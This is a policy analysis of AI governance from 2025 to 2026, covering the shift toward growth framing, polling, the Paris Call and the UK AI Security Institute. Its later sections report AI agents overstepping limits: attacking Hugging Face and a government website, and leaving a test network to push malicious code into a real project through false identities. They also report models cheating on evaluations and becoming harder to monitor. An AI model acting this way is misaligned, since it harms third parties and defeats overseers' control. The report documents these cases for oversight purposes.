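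It is harder to show that officials changed their minds as a result. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* suggests that some of the influence went from politics to companies, since companies that had called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 dropped the position as political power shifted. But its own example suggests that the companies moved first. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was essential, and 15 months later, about three months before Trump won the election, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

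Other lobbying came too late to explain the change. Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates friendly to AI, started in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. The companies also disagreed among themselves. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which Nvidia opposed. Lobbying probably did more to defeat or delay particular laws than to change how governments talked about AI.

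Takshashila Institution's *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (2026) suggests a more gradual cause. Investment in AI funds more lobbying every year, but the harms appear late, so the public demands rules after companies have gained influence. This would create steady pressure towards speed without anyone deciding to abandon safety.

### Backlash against early warnings

There is some evidence that failed predictions turned officials against safety. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Leicht describes a similar loss of trust over biological weapons. Advocates of AI safety used the danger of AI-assisted pathogens to make their case vivid, and some decision-makers came away thinking the danger was more urgent than it was. The advocates lost credibility when evidence suggested that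 the models of the time posed limited biological risk. Leicht shares the advocates' concerns, which gives the criticism some weight, but names no official who changed position.

Some of the hostility was unrelated to predictions about AI. Kraus reports that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is a polite name for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards aligned with censorship under Biden. This belief helps explain the change in the United States but can hardly explain the one in Australia. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe also don't all favour the same policy. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) criticises both the story of a superintelligence that destroys us and the story of a national race.

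### The case for putting opportunity first

The change could be right even if its motives were mixed. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, welcomed it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. The institute rejects the precautionary principle, under which a government holds a technology back until someone shows that it is safe. It prefers "permissionless innovation", where people may build and sell new things by default and governments deal with harms as they appear. In its view, Biden's policy treated AI as a danger to avoid before anyone knew what it would be good for.

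Delay also does harm, but people notice it less than they notice accidents, because a patient who gets a new treatment two years late rarely learns what held it up. R Street also repeats Vance's argument that restrictions favour large, established firms. It says Europe has few leading technology companies after 25 years of restrictive digital rules, and warns that autocratic states could take the place of weakened Western firms. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that existing laws can provide most of the regulation needed and that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back.

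Kraus thinks the retreat from safety is a gamble but gives another good argument for waiting, which is that early rules can rest on assumptions that later turn out to be wrong. For example, a law that requires one round of tests before release would rest on the assumption that a model stops changing after release, but future models may keep learning in use.

The academic article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the idea that regulation must make a country lose its lead. It cites a review of two decades of research on environmental regulation, which found fairly solid support for the claim that stricter rules lead to more innovation. But pollution control may be a poor guide to AI, and a country can innovate more and still fall behind a rival. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which Altman was already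 appealing to small business. It objects that the largest companies buy up AI startups or hire away their founders. That is a reason to doubt the motives behind the appeal, but compliance costs can still hurt small firms.

The better reply is that a serious accident could delay AI more than a modest safety rule would, because the public might stop trusting it. Parker argues that people need to know AI is safe before they will accept its wide use. Europe also has less venture capital than the United States, so R Street's comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from regulation.

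The case for focusing on AI opportunity is strongest against broad, costly rules for harms nobody has yet seen, and much weaker against government testing bodies. Leicht complains that early safety rules imposed their costs at once and promised benefits only later, yet singles out the AI safety institutes as the main success of the period. The institutes built expertise and met far less resistance than regulation.

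### What safety advocates say went wrong

Leicht's 2024 essay describes the two years after ChatGPT as a policy window, a short period when unusual attention lets advocates win measures that would normally fail. Leicht argues that they used it for binding rules that came too early, which created an organised opposition and gave them a partisan reputation. Leicht thinks they would have done better to secure funding and legal protection for the new institutes. The argument assumes that AI's dangers will grow gradually and give some warning, and Leicht accepts that it is less persuasive if the dangers arrive suddenly.

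The diagnosis became harsher after the Paris summit. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, argues that the methods of 2023 worked because politicians knew they were ignorant about AI. They wanted someone to explain it, and the experts who explained it added their own warnings. By 2025 politicians knew more, though less than they believed. The experts had also lost their neutrality, since an aide could find their position on SB 1047 with one search.

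Safety also lacked any other kind of political support. People told pollsters that they approved of it but did not vote on it. Republicans associated it with Democrats, who did little to defend it. A quiet deal between the parties was unlikely too, because such deals work best for cheap measures and many safety proposals looked expensive. This lack of support explains why the change met so little resistance better than it explains why governments wanted to change.

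In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assumes that political interest will always rise and fall. Whittlestone recommends making better arguments to officials and the public, and having proposals ready for when an incident or a startling new AI ability revives concern. Meanwhile, advocates can look for policies that reduce risk and also serve a goal the government already has. For example, AI for vaccine development could help against engineered pathogens and also appeal to a ministry that wants growth, and testing bodies can spot useful technology as well as threats.

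Whittlestone insists that the second benefit must be real. Even if it is, a government that pays for testing because it helps industry or defence has less reason to pay for tests that help neither.

### Did voters ask for it?

Surveys suggest that the public did not ask for the change. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of 5,119 US adults, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey (2026) found that 65%, including a majority of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

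Questions that set safety against speed produce similar results. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. The wording probably raised support for the rules, because "maintaining" them sounds moderate and data security is popular in its own right. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) still found a majority for stricter regulation when the question warned that China might take the lead. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

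The race with China matters to part of the public. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of respondents said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. Among Republicans the share was 54%, and among Democrats it was 34%. Trump's language therefore suited his voters better than the country as a whole.

The British and Australian publics were no keener on AI. Quinn's *Almost 40% of UK Public Sees AI as an Economic Threat* reported a poll by the Tony Blair Institute, which wants faster adoption of AI. The poll found that 39% of British adults saw AI as an economic threat and 20% as a source of growth. In Australia, 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, according to *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) by the Safe AI Campaign, which wants more regulation.

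Most of these surveys came after the change, so they can't show exactly what voters wanted in 2024. The longer trends are mixed. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Ipsos polls cited by Kraus show that people grew more positive about AI products between 2022 and 2024, by ten percentage points in France and Germany and four in the United States, though people may well enjoy a product and still want rules for it.

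Politicians could ignore these opinions because few people vote on them. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the November midterms. Only 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Politicians who promise growth are at least addressing something voters care about.

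### What the timing can and cannot settle

The pursuit of economic growth is the best single explanation for why governments changed their language in the same direction. Governments that faced no new party and no visible demand from voters still made the change, and most of them gave economic reasons. Neither Trump's election nor DeepSeek started the shift, since France and the Seoul summit came first. The Trump administration probably made the change faster and more open, above all in the United States and in countries that feared its tariffs.

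Nobody can yet say how much each cause contributed. The British plan, Trump's inauguration, the release of R1 and Vance's speech all fell within 30 days, so their timing can't be used to separate their effects. Public statements are also weak evidence, because officials who want lighter rules for the sake of growth often mention China too, as do lobbyists. Internal government records might show which argument persuaded ministers. Until those records are released, claims that a single company, speech or Chinese model turned governments away from safety are guesses.

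## Did the AI incidents of 2026 bring safety back?

Governments began to emphasize safety again in their statements in the second half of 2026, but they also continued to promote AI's opportunities. After AI models broke into the systems of outside companies and at least one government, several leaders who had spent 2025 promoting growth signed texts about independent testing and loss of control. Most of those texts also mentioned AI's expected benefits. In the United States, President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, but he also restricted one company's models and collected voluntary pledges from others.

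### From Mythos to the break-ins

In early June 2026, the G7's digital ministers still wrote mainly about growth. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that they called digital technologies central to innovation, productivity and competitiveness, though they also covered secure AI.

By then, Anthropic's Mythos family of models had worried security experts. The models were very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. Shortly before the G7 leaders met in Évian on 15 June, Trump told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, citing national security. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic took two models offline to comply but said the government's concern did not justify the order. The leaders then discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that would give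 allied countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. So the debate in June was mostly about who should be allowed to use a powerful tool, and the allies wanted more access to it.

The cases that companies disclosed from July on raised a different problem, because no hostile user was behind them. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic's models were also involved in security incidents during testing. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. Keeping such models away from foreigners would not have prevented these incidents, since the models were still in their developers'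 hands.

The heads of the companies then used the incidents to make a political argument. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and feared that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. OpenAI had cited that pressure when lobbying the Trump administration in 2025.

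The executives' warnings make it harder to say what influenced governments, because the leaders who spoke up later in September cited both the warnings and the incidents.

### Trump's "hoax" and the companies' pledges

Trump answered the executives in social media posts on 14 September. He wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax, compared the idea to climate change, and called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, says this recast the safety debate in starkly personal terms.

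He was more careful when speaking by phone to a technology conference the same day. CBN's *Whole Thing Is a Hoax* quotes him repeating the claim but adding that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently, without stopping an industry. He also said that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was leading China by a lot.

One of Trump's arguments conflicts with JD Vance's suspicion that leading companies want safety rules to protect them from competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The same rules can't both protect the leaders and ruin them, though different rules might do each. Both arguments conclude that the government should not do what the companies ask.

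Trump's actions fit a security framing better than his posts do. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, conceding that an AI company may need restraining. The June order treated Mythos as dangerous in foreign hands. He rejected only the idea that AI could be dangerous without an enemy to misuse it. Later in September he hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* calls the agreement mainly self-regulation.

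Some American politicians disagreed with Trump. Salon's *"Hoax": Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, were planning a joint event in favour of human control of AI. Members of both parties also supported an AI Kill Switch Act, based on the principle that people must be able to turn off any AI model.

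### A call from 22 leaders

On 21 September Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring countries together when a model crosses a set level of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed the call. None of them leads the United States, China, Britain or France.

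Those who endorsed mandatory testing included Anthony Albanese of Australia, Mark Carney of Canada and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, even though each had led a turn away from strict AI rules in 2025. All three had held office throughout, so a change of government doesn't explain these reversals. In Australia's case, the new incident had happened on a government website.

The Call is not binding, however, and does not specify which capabilities would trigger action. The new duties it asks for would mostly fall on foreign companies. An Australian leader, for example, gives up little by demanding mandatory tests of American models, so the signatures are better evidence that the signatories are worried than that they are willing to regulate at home.

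### The Paris Call

France, which had stayed out of the September text, produced its own on 9 November, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It came at the end of a meeting that President Macron held with about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists the leaders of eight other countries and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as participants.

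Six governments signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society organisations also signed. The full list, in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), includes Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked four months earlier. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but are not on the list the French president's office released. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, probably by mistake.

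The most detailed account of the contents is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The signatories agreed on three kinds of work:

- **Evaluation.** They will set up a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, building on the work of the Network of government testing bodies. The tests will concentrate on malicious use, above all in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Results that are not sensitive will go into a public repository in a standard format.
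- **Warnings.** They will strengthen early alerts and reports of serious incidents, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts test them, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

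The repository could make some unpublished government testing public. But the signatories decide what counts as sensitive, and biological and cyber results are the most likely to stay secret.

Critics mostly objected that the commitments are voluntary. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks a means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) noted that the Élysée's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

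The Élysée also claimed that the declaration was the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That is doubtful, because companies had already joined governments in the Bletchley statement on testing. The 2026 text is more detailed, but fewer governments support it, and the United States and Britain are no longer among them. Of its six government signatories, only France had not already backed the September call.

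### Two Paris texts, 21 months apart

France had hosted the 2025 summit too, so the two texts show how one government's priorities changed.

| | Summit statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 61 countries and regional blocs | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society bodies |
| Did not sign | United States, Britain | United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta |
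| First priorities | Access to AI, closing digital divides | AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available |
| Dangers named | Harm to the integrity of information | Cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |
| Place of safety | One of several questions for global reflection | The main subject |

The two meetings differed as much as the texts. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that the organisers in 2025 cut risk out rather than just lowering its priority. Speakers on new security threats had to present in hotels around the city, and the discussion of the *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment at that summit. In November 2026 he wrote that AI's rapid progress carried real risks for "our collective security", and that anticipating and controlling those risks had to be part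 of developing the technology. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces the post, which ends with the ambition to make AI "progress for all".

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also promotes AI's opportunities. Its second sentence describes responsible development and the adoption of reliable AI as "unprecedented drivers" of economic, scientific and social progress, and the signatories say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". In 2025 the French organisers had focused on adoption and moved the discussion of risk elsewhere, but by 2026 they were presenting safety as something adoption depends on.

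The comparison is limited because the documents served different purposes. The 2025 statement had to suit 61 governments and blocs with very different interests. The 2026 text came from a meeting about security risks, attended by people willing to discuss them, so it was bound to contain more about danger. Macron's words are better evidence of a change, since he was free to choose his emphasis both times.

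Britain's absence from the Paris Call is hard to explain from the wording. Britain had refused the 2025 statement partly because the text did not deal properly with national security, but the Paris Call covers cyber attacks and weapons at length. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, joined the meeting, offered AISI's expertise and planned to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He also spoke of AI's promise in treating cancer and dementia. Britain may have objected to a particular commitment or preferred to lead its own process, since it evidently did not object to the subject.

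### Guterres sets a deadline

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further than any of these governments. On 16 September he listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

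Guterres's speech is weak evidence that the incidents changed anyone's mind, because he had held similar views for years. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council about "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" and backed a new UN body for AI (CNN, *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI*, 2023). He also wanted a binding ban on fully automated weapons by 2026, and he was still asking for action against them in Barbados late that year. His term ends with the year, so responsibility for the new deadline will pass to a successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen when he spoke.

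Since 2023, the UN official's call for a UN institution has gained support from national leaders. In September 2026, the leaders of Germany, Australia, Singapore and South Africa also asked UN members to explore one, which is more notable than a UN official asking for one.

### Safety, security or both?

Loss of control is the best test of which framing came back, because a model can escape control without any hostile actor. The September call says AI must remain under human direction and control. The Paris Call covers both loss of control and malicious use, so that text fits both framings. Neither text would have needed to mention loss of control if its backers had been concerned only about terrorists and foreign states.

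The wording of titles is much weaker evidence. The English title of the Paris Call has both "safety" and "security", while the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) has only "sécurité", which can cover both meanings. The body of the French text does distinguish AI that is "sûre" from AI that is "sécurisée".

Britain moved more clearly towards security, though it still justified protection on economic grounds. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites run on. Two days later, the British government promised AISI more money and argued that Britain would realise AI's economic opportunities only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. Kanishka Narayan,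 the AI minister, spoke of staying ahead of threats "from cyberattacks to biological risks". Eight months earlier, in the same post, he had emphasised trust, adoption and growth in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*.

Incidents without a hostile actor led to talk of hostile threats partly because a hospital needs the same software repairs whether a criminal or a stray model attacks it. But the two framings call for different policies toward developers. A government can respond to an enemy by guarding the model and restricting who uses it, but if the model itself is the danger, someone has to examine it before and during its development, and the developer may have to slow down. The American government took the first approach in June, while the September call was for the second.

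Canada's government has promoted both AI opportunity and AI safety. Carney endorsed both calls, but his government had also launched a national strategy called "AI for All" in June and announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI company that itself signed the Paris Call. He emphasised opportunity while promising safety when he told reporters that Canada was not waiting for others to decide the future of AI and was building it "in the right way". The investment gives the government a financial stake in one of the companies it is asking to accept scrutiny.

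Overall, the evidence suggests that the safety and opportunity framings coexist. Many governments had presented safety as competing with opportunity, but their statements came to describe it as a condition for opportunity. The United States is the main exception, since its president combined opportunity with security and dismissed other safety concerns.

Nobody can tell yet whether this will last. All the statements came within five months of the attack on Hugging Face, and leaders nearly always promise action after a shock. The precedent is discouraging, since only 15 months passed between the Bletchley declaration and a Paris summit statement that named almost no dangers. A decline at the same speed would not be visible until early 2028. Better evidence would be something harder for governments or companies to accept than signing a statement, such as a law requiring tests, or results in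 the public repository that embarrass a developer who signed the Call.

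## What did renaming the British institute change?

Renaming AISI changed its remit slightly but did not narrow its research overall. In February 2025 the government removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and added crime. But AISI's research output then grew most on models that act against their developers' intentions, a danger that can arise without a criminal or foreign enemy. The new name best fits AISI's published capability tests of individual models, which came to focus on cyber attacks.

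### One change, explained three ways

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, argued that the institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its use across the economy. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to look for uses of AI in public services.

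The release is unclear about how much was new. National security and protection from crime would become "founding principles" of the British approach to AI from that day, but Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

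All the specific dangers in the Munich release involve people misusing AI, for chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud or images of child sexual abuse. The two texts for Parliament, the statement and the letter, repeat most of that list, but they also cite the *International AI Safety Report* and warn that risks may come "from the models themselves". Someone who read only the press release would reasonably have concluded that the government was no longer interested in loss-of-control risks.

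All three texts present the institute as useful to growth. In the written statement, Kyle described the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the prosperity it should bring, then said that none of it was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents". British ministers were therefore calling protection a condition of growth well before the incidents of 2026 made that argument common.

### What left the remit, what joined it and what stayed

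Kyle told Onwurah that AISI would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. Kyle did not describe either as testing frontier models.

Dropping bias and freedom of speech narrowed AISI's formal scope, because the government's 2023 definition of AI safety had covered every kind of harm from AI, but AISI lost little in practice. Judging by their titles and descriptions, none of the 25 posts on its blog before the renaming was mainly about either subject.

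Ministers may have had an American audience in mind when they excluded the two subjects even though AISI had barely touched them, but Kyle did not give this as a reason. Some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a cover for censorship, and most of the companies that AISI tests are American.

The additions were more concrete. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and one of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, on AI's scientific abilities that have both civilian and military uses. Other partners included the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security.

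Kyle also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He praised American companies for taking security risks seriously but wanted everyone's models scrutinised. DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model, a month earlier. Anybody can download and run such a model, so testers need no agreement with its developer. AISI later published several tests of Chinese open-weight models.

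Loss of control stayed in UK AISI's remit. After the renaming, the institute published a list of the risks it was working on, which included cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and "autonomous systems". The last covers AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. AISI said the list might change as governments and researchers learned more about new risks.

### What AISI published before and after

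A remit can still include a subject that staff have stopped working on, so the published output is a better test. Before the renaming, AISI published 25 blog posts between February 2024 and 10 February 2025, or about two a month. After it, AISI published 72 between 11 March 2025 and 26 October 2026, or nearly four a month. The table sorts the posts by main subject, based on their titles and short descriptions. Alignment means whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend, and control means limiting the damage from one that does not.

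| Main subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do (cyber attacks, biology, copying themselves) | 3 (12%) | 11 (15%) |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 (4%) | 7 (10%) |
| Alignment, control and oversight | 1 (4%) | 15 (21%) |
| Effects on users and society | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Crime | 0 | 3 (4%) |
| Testing methods and tools | 9 (36%) | 12 (17%) |
| Partnerships, strategy and other news | 9 (36%) | 16 (22%) |

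AISI's work on alignment, control and oversight grew far more than its other work. In November 2025 it described alignment tests of three Claude models, including a version that Anthropic had not yet released. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in July it reported finding models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It also attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI runs with partners, had £27 million by February 2026 and chose 60 research projects for its first grants.

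The renaming probably did not cause this growth. AISI was already planning research on loss of control in August 2024, and its staff had much more to study once models could work alone for hours. But the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government had made the institute concerned only with crime and espionage.

Work on how AI affects people also continued. In September 2025 AISI published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December the journal *Science* published AISI's experiments on how AI persuades people. In 2026 AISI studied flattery by chatbots, whether models admit to being AI when asked, and how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. None of these topics obviously belongs at a security institute. Crime, which featured prominently in the Munich announcement, accounts for only three of the 72 posts.

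Reports on the abilities of single models changed more. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had covered much more than cyber skills, and one on OpenAI's o1 followed in December 2024. The blog then lists no such report on a new model until spring 2026. Testing continued during that gap, and British testers spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards. When the reports resumed, on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, they covered only cyber abilities. The narrower focus could reflect the security framing, or simply how fast those abilities were improving.

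The number of tests grew more slowly than the number of posts. The science department's annual report (DSIT, 2026) puts the total number of models tested at more than 30 by the end of March 2026, up from 16 in November 2024. If the total is close to 30, AISI tested new models no faster after the renaming than in its first year, though each test may well have taken more work.

Blog posts are a rough measure of what a research body does. A post announcing a partnership counts as much as one reporting a year of experiments, and another reader would move several posts to different rows. But a few such moves would not account for the difference between 1 and 15 posts on alignment and control. Other output supports the same conclusion. In November 2025, AISI (2025) announced ten papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on subjects from misuse safeguards to loss of control.

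The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined two years of evaluations and covered both sides of the institute's remit. It gave the public averages and trends, though the public had seen few results for individual models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) summarises the report as finding that models could complete cyber tasks that normally need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Models also succeeded more than 60% of the time on test tasks related to copying themselves, but were unlikely to copy themselves in the real world under the conditions of the time.

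A year later AISI published two results within about a day of each other, one on each kind of danger. The first was about hacking. AISI had spent five months building its hardest cyber test so far, a simulated company network called "Zero Energy". According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two OpenAI models solved it, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result does not show that they could break into a well-defended company. AISI still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

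The second result was about monitoring models and did not involve an attacker. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests to track whether such monitoring still works. They found that many of the properties it relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. AISI's summary for general readers, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that "alignment is not solved".

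### Objections to the new remit

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected on the day of the announcement. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. Khlaaf argued that such models have security weaknesses and that adversaries could extract sensitive data from models trained on it. Khlaaf feared that AISI would examine these systems superficially "under the banner of security" and clear them before they were ready, and wanted evaluators who were insulated from industry partnerships.

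Kyle's letter partly answers the first point. It describes the laboratory as helping to assess what advanced AI can do in science and does not mention approving AI for the armed forces. None of AISI's later blog posts is about a military system, but that is weak reassurance because a government would probably keep such work secret.

The point about industry has become more pressing since then. AISI has signed research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered the government large amounts of free AI use for a biosecurity laboratory. But AISI has also published results unfavourable to its partners. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI would have had good reason to leave that finding out if it had become lenient toward the companies.

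Rost rates six systems for governing AI against principles from political theory and finds AISI's legitimacy "strained". Rost writes that ministers narrowed its scope within 15 months in a decision that was "political rather than technical", and that excluding bias and wider social harms raises doubts about whose concerns it serves. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgements, and they don't account for the studies of voters, persuasion and work that AISI kept publishing.

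Elected ministers normally choose what their departments work on, so a political decision about a public body is not wrong in itself. Kyle also defended the choice to Parliament in writing. The stronger part of the objection is that he wrote to MPs only after announcing the change abroad, and that a later minister could drop AISI's work on loss of control just as easily, because the institute has no basis in statute.

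Some MPs had the opposite worry, that AISI's tests achieve too little. In the Commons in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's work had not stopped Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. A minister had just told MPs that AISI put Britain at the international frontier and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots. Dodds was arguing for compulsory vetting before release. AISI can find and report faults, but it cannot block a model's release, and the renaming did not change that.

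### The July 2026 test that reached a real project

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI cyber evaluation took actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In ten runs they went outside it, and AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

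In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended more on alert people than on technical barriers.

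AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools; they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually does. AISI accepted that it should have reconsidered the internet access sooner as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live, but AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Mistakes in some of the tasks also led the agents to conclude, wrongly, that they had no legitimate way to succeed. These mistakes do not fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

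AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task is solvable. It also planned an outside review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In October, AISI (2026) published a second investigation, this time of the models' behaviour. Staff replayed the scenario in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

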